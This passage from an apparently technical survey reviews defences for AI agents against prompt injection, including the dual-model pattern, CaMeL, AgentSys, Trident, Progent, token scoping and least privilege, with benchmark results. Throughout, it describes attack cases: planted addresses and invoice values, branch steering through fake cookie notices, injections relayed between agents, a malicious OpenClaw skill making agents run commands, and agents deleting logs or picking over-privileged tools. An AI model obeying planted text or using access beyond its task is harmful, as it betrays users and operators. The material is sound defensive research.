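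A looser version fixes only the set of tools. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.3 percent of AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against this version with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 30.7 percent against an undefended agent. If the task needs the email tool, an injection can still make the agent email someone else.

### A planning model and a reading model

Many plans need a value that sits inside untrusted text, such as an address in an email, so some model has to read the text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the division of work that FIDES later adopted. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them and gives the privileged model only a name for each untrusted value. To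 summarise an email, the privileged model outputs instructions to summarise $VAR1 (the email) and show the user $VAR2 (the summary), without reading either.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. Untrusted text can also get in when users paste material from strangers into their requests. A summary containing an injection might persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website.

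Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, pointed out a further flaw. If the plan says to take an address from a file and send a document there, an attacker who can edit the file can have the document sent to an address they choose, even though the privileged model planned every step.

### CaMeL: a program whose values carry tags

Their own system, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, adds a check on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from the paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form:

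```
notes = find_meeting_notes("latest")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches tags, which the paper calls capabilities, to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Derived values inherit them, as with the labels in FIDES, so the address carries the meeting notes as its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

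Suppose the email policy allows a document to be sent to anyone who already has permission to read it, and asks the user to approve any other recipient. Suppose someone has also planted a false address for Bob in the notes.

| Step | What the planted line can change | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | Nothing, because the program is already written | Tags the notes with their source and readers |
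| Extract the document's name | The name | Tags the name as derived from the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | The address | Tags the address as derived from the notes |
| Fetch the document | Which document arrives | Tags it with the people who may read it |
| Send the email | The recipient | Finds that the recipient is not a permitted reader and asks the user |

The plain dual-model design would have run the last step. CaMeL's policy blocks the false address but not every false value. If the planted line changes the document's name to that of another file Bob may read, the policy still allows the step, and Bob gets the wrong file.

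Because the plan is a program, software can also check it before it runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, models every path the program could take and tests rules that apply to whole runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, after all the earlier analysis had run. CaMeLoT rejects the program at the start and shows the privileged model the path that breaks the rule, so that the model can write a better program.

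*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that the interpreter updates a variable's tags only when the program assigns it a value, but a skipped assignment can also reveal information. For example, a variable might start as "rich" and change only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its original value and its public tag, so anyone who can read it learns that the balance is high. The second is that CaMeL reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can leak that secret bit by bit. The tags therefore guarantee less than they appear to, but both leaks need a program written in a particular way. They are hard to trigger through an injection because CaMeL's privileged model writes the program without reading any untrusted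 text.

Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents and proved its tracking rules sound in the proof checker Lean. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the two that succeeded, the agent's own plan had declared untrusted data trustworthy, which the language permits.

### What CaMeL costs

Several research groups have run CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, and none recorded a successful attack. *Trident* (2026), which presents a successor to CaMeL, reports that when there was no attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed from 82.5 to 42.3 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 86.6 to 46.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and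 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

The policies account for much of CaMeL's drop in completed tasks. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that switching the policies on halved the number CaMeL completed. In the *Trident* tests, a denial ended the run, although CaMeL's design allows it to ask the user instead. Asking made a large difference for FIDES, which with Sonnet 4.5 completed 38.1 percent of tasks when the software refused every doubtful call and 84.5 percent when the researchers approved every request. CaMeL would probably complete many more tasks too if it asked the user, but it would then depend on the user's attention.

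The fixed plan itself reduces task completion less, and the loss shrinks as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL needs tool descriptions that specify the format of each tool's results, because the model has to write code for data it has not seen.

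AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show how much protection the newest models gain from fixing the plan. Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of them with no defence, and GPT-5.5 did the same on a multi-agent version. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models are immune, since adaptive attackers in a large public competition broke every frontier model tested. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection against added steps does not depend on how well the model resists attacks.

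### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably guarantee safety, so they ask what a more limited agent can do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

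| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents that the plan leaves open |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
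| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name | Falsify those values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first action but not the reply |

Map-reduce suits a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at worst be wrongly included. Context-minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker, such as a customer trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's question into a database query, the software deletes the question from the model's context, and the model answers from the query results.

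The paper applies these six patterns to ten kinds of application. An email and calendar assistant can use plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern or code-then-execute. The paper recommends only the dual-model pattern for a software engineering agent, which may have to read unfamiliar code and documentation at any point.

### AgentSys: isolated readers without a fixed plan

AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, lets the main agent choose each step as it goes. It keeps raw tool results out of that agent's context because an injection there could influence every later step. On tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5 percent of the time when the injection arrived with the first result, 15.4 percent with the second and 5.9 percent with the third.

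With each tool call, the main agent specifies which fields to return, such as a list of names and email addresses. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw result in its own context and returns those fields. If the worker tries to take a further action with side effects, another model, the validator, reviews the call. The validator receives the user's request and the list of calls but none of the untrusted text. If it rejects the call, a third model strips anything that looks like an instruction from the tool result, and the worker tries again, up to a set limit.

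Wen and colleagues compared the systems on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini throughout.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 |

With isolated workers but no validator or clean-up, only 2.2 percent of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection comes from the isolation. The slight gain in completed tasks may come from the shorter context, since models tend to perform worse as irrelevant text accumulates.

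Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, AgentSys's main agent reads the answers returned to it. A field meant for a name can hold a sentence, because the software checks only that the answer is valid JSON, a standard data format. The validator also does not review the main agent's own calls. When Wen and colleagues aimed attacks at this return channel, the success rate rose to 1.4 percent with a hand-written attack and 2.1 percent with an automated one that repeatedly refined its text. The automated attack reached 6.9 percent on the banking tasks. AgentSys is therefore much less likely to be compromised than an ordinary agent, with tolerable drawbacks, but it does not guarantee protection.

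### What an attacker can still do under a fixed plan

The most direct attack is to put a false value in a field that the plan leaves open. A planted line can change a figure in a summary or the amount on an invoice. A policy can cap a payment or restrict its recipient, but it cannot detect a false invoice. Tool-call policies also cannot catch misleading answers, such as the false bank details a user received in the Copilot case.

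False values can also determine which steps run. If a program contains a branch such as "if the email confirms the venue, book it", an attacker who writes the email decides which way the program goes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what is showing. Their privileged model writes a plan in advance that covers all the possibilities. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of it never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models.

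All those branches give an attacker more to exploit. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement that imitates such a notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site without adding a step to the plan. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because a click at certain coordinates might do anything. Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, and devised attacks that exposed the limits of both.

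A fixed plan also covers only one request. When the next one arrives, the privileged model writes a new plan. If its context includes the earlier conversation, it may read a summary that came from a poisoned email. The 2025 attack on Google's assistant relied on this kind of delay. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against carrying such history into a later run. When a new task begins, *Trident*'s design treats everything written by earlier agent tasks as untrusted.

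Untrusted text can gain authority in the same way when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and all the remaining successful attacks worked this way. Sending instructions and data through separate channels, with the tags intact, reduced the rate to zero.

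### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some requests call for steps that depend on data the agent has yet to read. *Trident* distinguishes three levels of detail in requests. "Email Jane that I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies the whole action. "Finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about the buffet" specifies whose requests to follow and their topic, but not the tasks themselves. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and no policy can reliably separate Jane's wishes from an attacker's additions to her email.

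Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way, so its results overstate how well designs that fix the plan perform. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark in which nearly every task has this dependence. CaMeL completed 7.4 percent of its tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Across 1,215 runs with and without attacks, the GPT-4.1 agent finished 116. In 574 others, a policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, also found severe losses for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan.

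A fixed plan can also go wrong without an attacker. On AssetOpsBench, some specialist agents that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a close match instead. The coordinating program, written before the agents replied, continued with the wrong data.

*Trident* lets the plan change but limits how much untrusted text can influence it. The planning model queries a quarantined model and receives only answers from a fixed range. Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email. A yes-or-no answer about whether the email contains an invoice carries one bit of information. An answer identifying which of three approved suppliers sent it carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The invoice amount stays hidden from the planning model, and the account number comes from the company's own supplier records. A third model generates the task's policies from the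 user's request before the email is read, within limits set by an administrator.

The software counts the answers against an influence budget of β bits, and signals such as a refused call against a feedback budget of σ bits. With the model's randomness and the user's decisions held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of actions. The bound is exact but high. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence alone, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the results below come from the hidden values, the policies and the approvals.

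Across four models, the system in *Trident* completed 54 to 74 percent of ReplanInject tasks under attack and asked the user for about one approval per run. If the user approved everything, 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 13 to 68 percent against undefended agents. No attacks succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action. The system was weakest on tasks of the "do what the email says" kind, where 14 to 28 percent of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. A run cost 10 to 24 US cents, at least several times the cost of running an undefended agent.

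### Fixed plans in products

Google's Chrome browser borrows from this work but departs from its central rule by letting the Gemini model that plans its actions read web pages. Google says this exposes the planner to injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the actions the planner proposes. Its design is partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic in the business version sees only metadata about each proposed action and can veto the action. Text on a page therefore cannot reach the critic directly, but the critic is still a model and may misjudge an action.

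Smaller vendors have followed the original pattern more closely. Iskhakov (2025), in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, describes his company Archestra's version, which is modelled on the children's game Guess Who?, where players learn about a hidden card only by asking questions. Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one step at a time, has a released implementation for the company's Agent Framework. This implementation can ask the user to approve calls that break its policy. With approvals on, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 73 percent of ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1 and 90 percent with Sonnet 4.5. After such a read, only the user's judgement could stop calls that broke the policy.

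## Limiting what an agent is permitted to do

Label checks and fixed plans sometimes let a harmful call through, for example when someone mislabels a source or a user approves the wrong request. The damage then depends on the agent's permissions. An assistant that can open only one folder can't leak the rest of the disk, however an attacker words the planted text. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its current task needs.

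Least privilege is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attributes this to the variety of their tasks, which users describe in ordinary language and which may involve several systems, with the agent choosing its tools as it works. An operator who can't predict the next task has to either grant enough access for any task or let the agent keep stopping to ask for more.

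### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988, after an incident with a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system had checked only the compiler's permission to write there, not the user's.

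An agent with broad rights is open to the same misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then have the agent change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work. More ordinary examples of excessive rights in the guidance are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

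Checking the rights of the person who made the request prevents the misuse that Hardy described. A junior employee can't use the procurement agent to approve a payment if the payment system checks the employee's authority. But this check doesn't stop instructions planted in text that the agent reads, because the agent still makes the resulting call in the user's name. Defending against that attack requires giving the agent narrower permissions than the user has.

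### Rights for agents and for their tools

Under the ATLAS controls, an agent that represents one person has delegated access, meaning some of that person's rights. The person's rights are an upper limit, because MITRE also recommends least privilege.

An agent that serves many people can't inherit one person's rights, and some agents, such as a help-desk agent that resets passwords, need powers that ordinary users don't have. For both kinds, ATLAS recommends role-based or attribute-based access control. With role-based control, the operator defines a role, such as "help-desk agent", and lists its permissions. The role might let the agent reset any employee's password. With attribute-based control, a rule decides each request from facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Such a rule could let the agent reset only the password of the person who opened the support ticket,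 and only while the ticket remains open. This rule also prevents the confused-deputy problem, because its decision depends on who is asking.

Shared tools can also become confused deputies. If five agents use a database connector that logs in with its own powerful account, all five effectively have that account's rights. Under the ATLAS control, the connector would take on the restrictions of the agent calling it. Operators can often set this up in a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. In more complex cases, they have to configure the tool itself.

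In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE listed the controls on agents' permissions as defenses against malicious web pages, poisoned memory and stolen credentials. It listed the control on tools as a defense against poisoned add-ons, stolen credentials and the destruction of data. It listed none of these controls as a defense against data theft through the agent's tools, although limiting the files an agent can read reduces what it can leak.

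### Twelve invoices among 6,000 files

Together, these controls suggest a rule for every request. If *U* is the set of things the user may do, *R* the set that the agent's role allows and *T* the set that the task needs, the agent's effective permissions are

E = U ∩ R ∩ T.

An action must belong to all three sets. Suppose Anna asks her company's accounting agent to summarise twelve invoices. She may read, edit, share or delete any of 6,000 files. The agent serves the whole accounts department and may read and edit 2,000 files, including 500 payroll files that Anna is not allowed to open. The following totals count each combination of a file and an action as one permission.

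| Limit | Files | Actions | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's rights (U) | 6,000 | Read, edit, share, delete | 24,000 |
| Agent's role (R) | 2,000 | Read, edit | 4,000 |
| Anna's rights and the role (U ∩ R) | 1,500 | Read, edit | 3,000 |
| Task (T) | 12 | Read | 12 |
| All three limits (U ∩ R ∩ T) | 12 | Read | 12 |

Suppose one invoice contains an injection. With all of Anna's rights, the agent could share or delete any of the 6,000 files. With the first two limits, it could still read and alter 1,500. With all three, it can only read the twelve invoices that Anna asked about, so the injection can falsify the summary but can't affect any other file.

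The task limit removes 2,988 of the 3,000 permissions that remain after the other two limits, but those two limits still matter. Anna's own rights keep her from using the agent to read the payroll files. The role keeps the agent from deleting or sharing files even if someone defines the task too broadly. If one of the twelve invoices is in a folder that Anna can't open, the agent gets eleven and has to report that one is missing.

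*T* is also the hardest set to determine. An administrator can set up Anna's rights and the agent's role in advance, but what a task needs is known only once she makes the request. Software can find "the twelve March invoices" from file names and dates without opening any files. If Anna asks for every invoice that mentions a late fee, the agent has to read all the invoices to find the right ones, so *T* has to cover all of them.

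### Tokens, scopes and stored credentials

These limits work only if the file service enforces them. An agent that logs in with Anna's password can do whatever Anna can, regardless of the task. Operators can instead give it an access token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission. One way to obtain a narrow token is token exchange, an extension of the OAuth standard that many websites use when a user lets one application access another:

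1. Anna signs in and agrees to let the agent act for her.
2. The software around the model sends her token and the agent's own credential to an authorisation server, and requests a token for this task.
3. The server compares the request with Anna's rights and the agent's role. It issues a token that goes beyond neither.
4. The software attaches the new token to each request it sends to the file service.
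5. The file service checks the token, then returns the file or refuses.

In Anna's case, the token might contain these fields.

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and actor | Anna, through the accounting agent | Confusion between Anna's actions and the agent's |
| Scope | Read the twelve March invoices | Editing, sharing or deleting files, or reading others |
| Audience | The file service | Use of the token on email or payroll |
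| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Use of a stolen token the next day |

Many services offer only broad scopes, such as "read all files". With such a service, the operator needs a gateway in front of it that has the list of twelve files and rejects requests for any others.

MCP applies the same idea to connections between agents and tool servers. Its June 2025 revision requires a server that uses the protocol's authorisation scheme to reject any token issued for a different server. It also forbids the server to pass the agent's token to another service, so the server must obtain a separate token for that connection. Without these rules, a token meant for one tool could give access to several systems. But the scheme is optional in that revision. Servers on the user's own machine normally take their credentials from local settings, where a key that never expires may remain for months.

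Even a narrow token can be misused if permissions are checked only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the result. An attacker who later compromises one of the agent's components can call sensitive account functions, because nothing checks the permissions again. The guidance recommends checking permissions for every request and issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions. It also says agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

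Wherever possible, operators should keep tokens out of the model's reach. The model outputs a request, such as to read invoice 7, and a separate program adds the token before sending the request to the file service. An injection can't make the model reveal a token that never enters its context. But the separate program must run where the agent's commands can't read its files. OpenClaw lacked this protection because it kept its keys in a plain-text file and its commands could read the whole machine. A hijacked agent can also still request any action the token allows, so the token has to permit only a narrow set of actions. In September, the US standards agency NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for online services in general on protecting tokens from exposure and misuse.

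An agent's permissions should end when its job does. ATLAS lists decommissioning as a control for single-user agents, because a forgotten agent may still have working credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing to serve any agent or key missing from it. An operator who retires an agent can close its remaining access by removing its registry entry and revoking its tokens.

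### Two OpenClaw agents with too much access

Two cases in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation show what happens without these limits. In one, AML.CS0048, dated 25 January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels exposed to the internet. Some required no login, and he showed that a misconfigured proxy let him bypass authentication. According to MITRE, he could get keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and links for connecting a device to a Signal account from the agents' configuration. He could also type requests into the chat window, which in at least one instance let him run commands with full administrator rights inside the agent's container.

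Proper authentication on the exposed OpenClaw panel would have kept an intruder out, and better handling of credentials would have limited what an intruder could take once inside. A thief can keep using a copied long-lived key after the owner closes the panel. If the agent had used short-lived tokens that neither the panel nor the model could read, an intruder would have had to work through the agent while the panel was open. Delegated access would not have secured the chat window, because OpenClaw treated anyone who typed there as its owner, so an intruder would still have had whatever rights the owner had delegated to the agent.

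In AML.CS0049, from the following day, O'Reilly published a skill on ClawdHub, a registry where OpenClaw users share skills, which are add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. When an agent ran the skill, a prompt injection in it made the agent execute a command that contacted O'Reilly's server. He used this access only to warn the users, but an attacker could have delivered malware.

According to ATLAS, 16 different users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. MITRE's investigation also mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but links that figure to flaws in an API (a programming interface) that created false trust in the skill. The 16 users are therefore the better measure of how many people the demonstration reached.

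In OpenClaw, third-party skills had the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its persistent memory. MITRE recommends the control on tool permissions for this problem, but that control gives a tool the same restrictions as the agent calling it, and OpenClaw's agent had few. A third-party skill therefore also needs its own limit, which amounts to adding a fourth set to the intersection. A weather skill, for example, might be allowed to contact one weather service but not to run commands.

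### How much unneeded access agents have

Excessive access is common in published skills. *SkillScope* (2026) found 2,211 over-privileged skills in the "tools" category, 33.55 percent of all the over-privileged skills it identified, which implies a total of about 6,600. Some skills collected more data than their task needed, and slightly more took actions that the task did not need. The excess came mainly from the skills' written instructions, so a scanner that examines only their code would miss much of it.

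Most of the available figures on excess permissions describe software other than running agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites two such figures. A vendor's analysis found that cloud identities used only 1 percent of their permissions, and a study found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. These figures show how readily unused permissions accumulate in the systems where companies now install agents.

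Agents often choose tools with more privileges than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less privileged tool was enough. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used an over-privileged tool less than 10 percent of the time. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, across 544 scenarios, six of eleven agents used one in more than 30 percent of cases. Over-privileged tool use increased after a tool failed, when many agents switched to broader tools instead of trying another limited one.

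An operator could try to guide these choices by telling the model how powerful each tool is. MCP lets servers attach hints about what a tool does. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use those hints. Even if the hints help, a hijacked model can ignore them, so the operator still needs to enforce the limits outside the model.

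### Predicting permissions from a request

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how much task-based limits add to role-based ones. The test used 600 requests across six departments of a fictional company. The dataset lists which of 15 permissions each request needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Each permission counts for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 scores 31.

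A fixed limit for each department removed 27.9 percent of this weighted access. Adding a classifier, which reads each request and predicts the permissions it needs, raised the reduction to 84.4 percent. The classifier was a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples in its prompt.

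| Result on the 100 test requests | Small trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests given at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Requests denied at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Average excess, in risk points | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Claude Haiku allowed more tasks to run, while the small classifier granted fewer permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10 percent of requests and reach an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No tested setting of either classifier met both conditions. The 84.4 percent figure also counts permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, so it overstates the useful reduction.

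A further layer that prohibited risky combinations of permissions added no measurable benefit over the classifier alone. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the prohibitions removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the access that three departments' limits allowed. They also blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

This design sets permissions before the agent starts work, so a web page the agent reads later can't widen them. But if an attacker can alter the task description, the classifier may grant whatever permissions the altered description appears to need. The evidence also comes from only one synthetic company, and a real one would have messier requests and more kinds of permission.

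### Progent: rules that change during a task

Some permissions can't be predicted from the request because the agent learns what it has to do along the way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent works, while ordinary software enforces the policy. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example allowing Slack messages to only one recipient. The software checks the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule matches.

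In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy develops as follows.

| What the agent has read | Proposed change | How Progent handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Uses this as the initial policy |
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Asks for approval |
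| The user's Slack details | Allow Slack messages only to that user | Accepts automatically |
| A recent email with an injection asking for the inbox | Allow the agent to send email | Asks for approval, which the approver can refuse |

The distinction between widening and narrowing a policy does not depend on a language model's judgement. Let *A(P)* be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

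A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The software classifies each policy change as a narrowing or an expansion, and an expansion needs approval. The sets of allowed calls can be enormous, since an argument may be any number or piece of text, so the software can't compare them call by call. Instead, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to search for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an injection has manipulated the model that writes the policies.

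The system also tries to keep injections away from that model. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update without seeing the result. It reads the result only if it answers yes. An organisation can add permanent rules that take priority over the task's policy, so no update can permit something the organisation has forbidden.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the policy writer.

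| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Careful human review of the initial policy and expansions | 0% |

Only 6 percent of proposed updates were expansions. Task completion with Progent stayed close to that of the undefended agent, partly because the researchers always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive data. CaMeL, in contrast, had large measured losses. But Progent's guarantee is weaker, because it doesn't track whether a value came from an untrusted source, so an injection can still influence any call that the policy permits.

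In the test that produced the 1.0 percent result, the researchers approved every expansion of permissions to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions does not cover it. Attacks still rarely succeeded because the policy-writing model usually did not propose the permissions they needed. Three kinds of attack on the update process, including an automated one, raised the success rate only slightly. With other policy-writing models, the rate stayed below 5 percent. The zero in the last row depends on the user recognising malicious recipients and refusing unrestricted access to sensitive tools.

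Policy errors were more frequent on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks, where Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools that the model allowed because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero, but an operator installing a new tool may not know whether to trust it.

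*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct policies and that a malicious tool result might trigger an update that loosens them. The solver prevents silent loosening, but it cannot determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Alice's request for a Slack summary and an attacker's request for the inbox both appear as expansions, so the approver has to know which one belongs to the task.

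Progent's coverage also depends on how an operator installs it. It can sit between an existing agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent's code, but it then misses tools built into the agent, such as a command line that doesn't pass through MCP. Building Progent into the agent covers those tools too, although rules about arguments still don't work well for commands.

### Official guidance on agent identity

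A service has to identify an agent before it can limit what that agent does. In guidance released on 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners recommend giving every agent a separate cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. If several agents share a key, an operator can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the rest, and an attacker who steals the key can impersonate any of them.

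The guidance recommends that agents and services verify each other's identities whenever they communicate. Even an agent or service with an approved identity should not be trusted in everything. In one of the guidance's examples, other agents rely on a procurement agent's decisions without checking them, so an attacker who compromises that agent can influence the others. Each delegation between agents should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

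NIST is working on more detailed advice. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Drawing on the comments, NIST warned that many weak practices around agents are decades-old problems in identity management, and advised developers to build on established standards.

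The work had not produced a finished standard for agents by late 2026. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on agent identity, came out in October, and the project was still taking comments on a rolling basis. Companies can already use OAuth, short-lived tokens and separate agent accounts, but they have to decide for themselves how to combine them. The joint guidance from May lists recommended practices but doesn't measure how well any of them work against attacks.

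### Harm within the permissions a task needs

Permissions can't stop an attack that uses only the rights the task requires. A false account number on an invoice, for example, can mislead an agent that already has the right to pay. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. They also removed two AgentDojo tests in which planted text persuaded the agent to book a different, but legitimate, hotel. The user had asked for a hotel booking, so no rule about tools could distinguish the attacker's preferred hotel from the others.

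It isn't always obvious whether narrower permissions would prevent an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has write access across company computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Narrower permissions would prevent this, because installing a patch doesn't require permission to delete logs. But they wouldn't stop an attacker who persuades the agent to install a harmful patch, because that takes only the permission to replace software, which the agent needs for its job.

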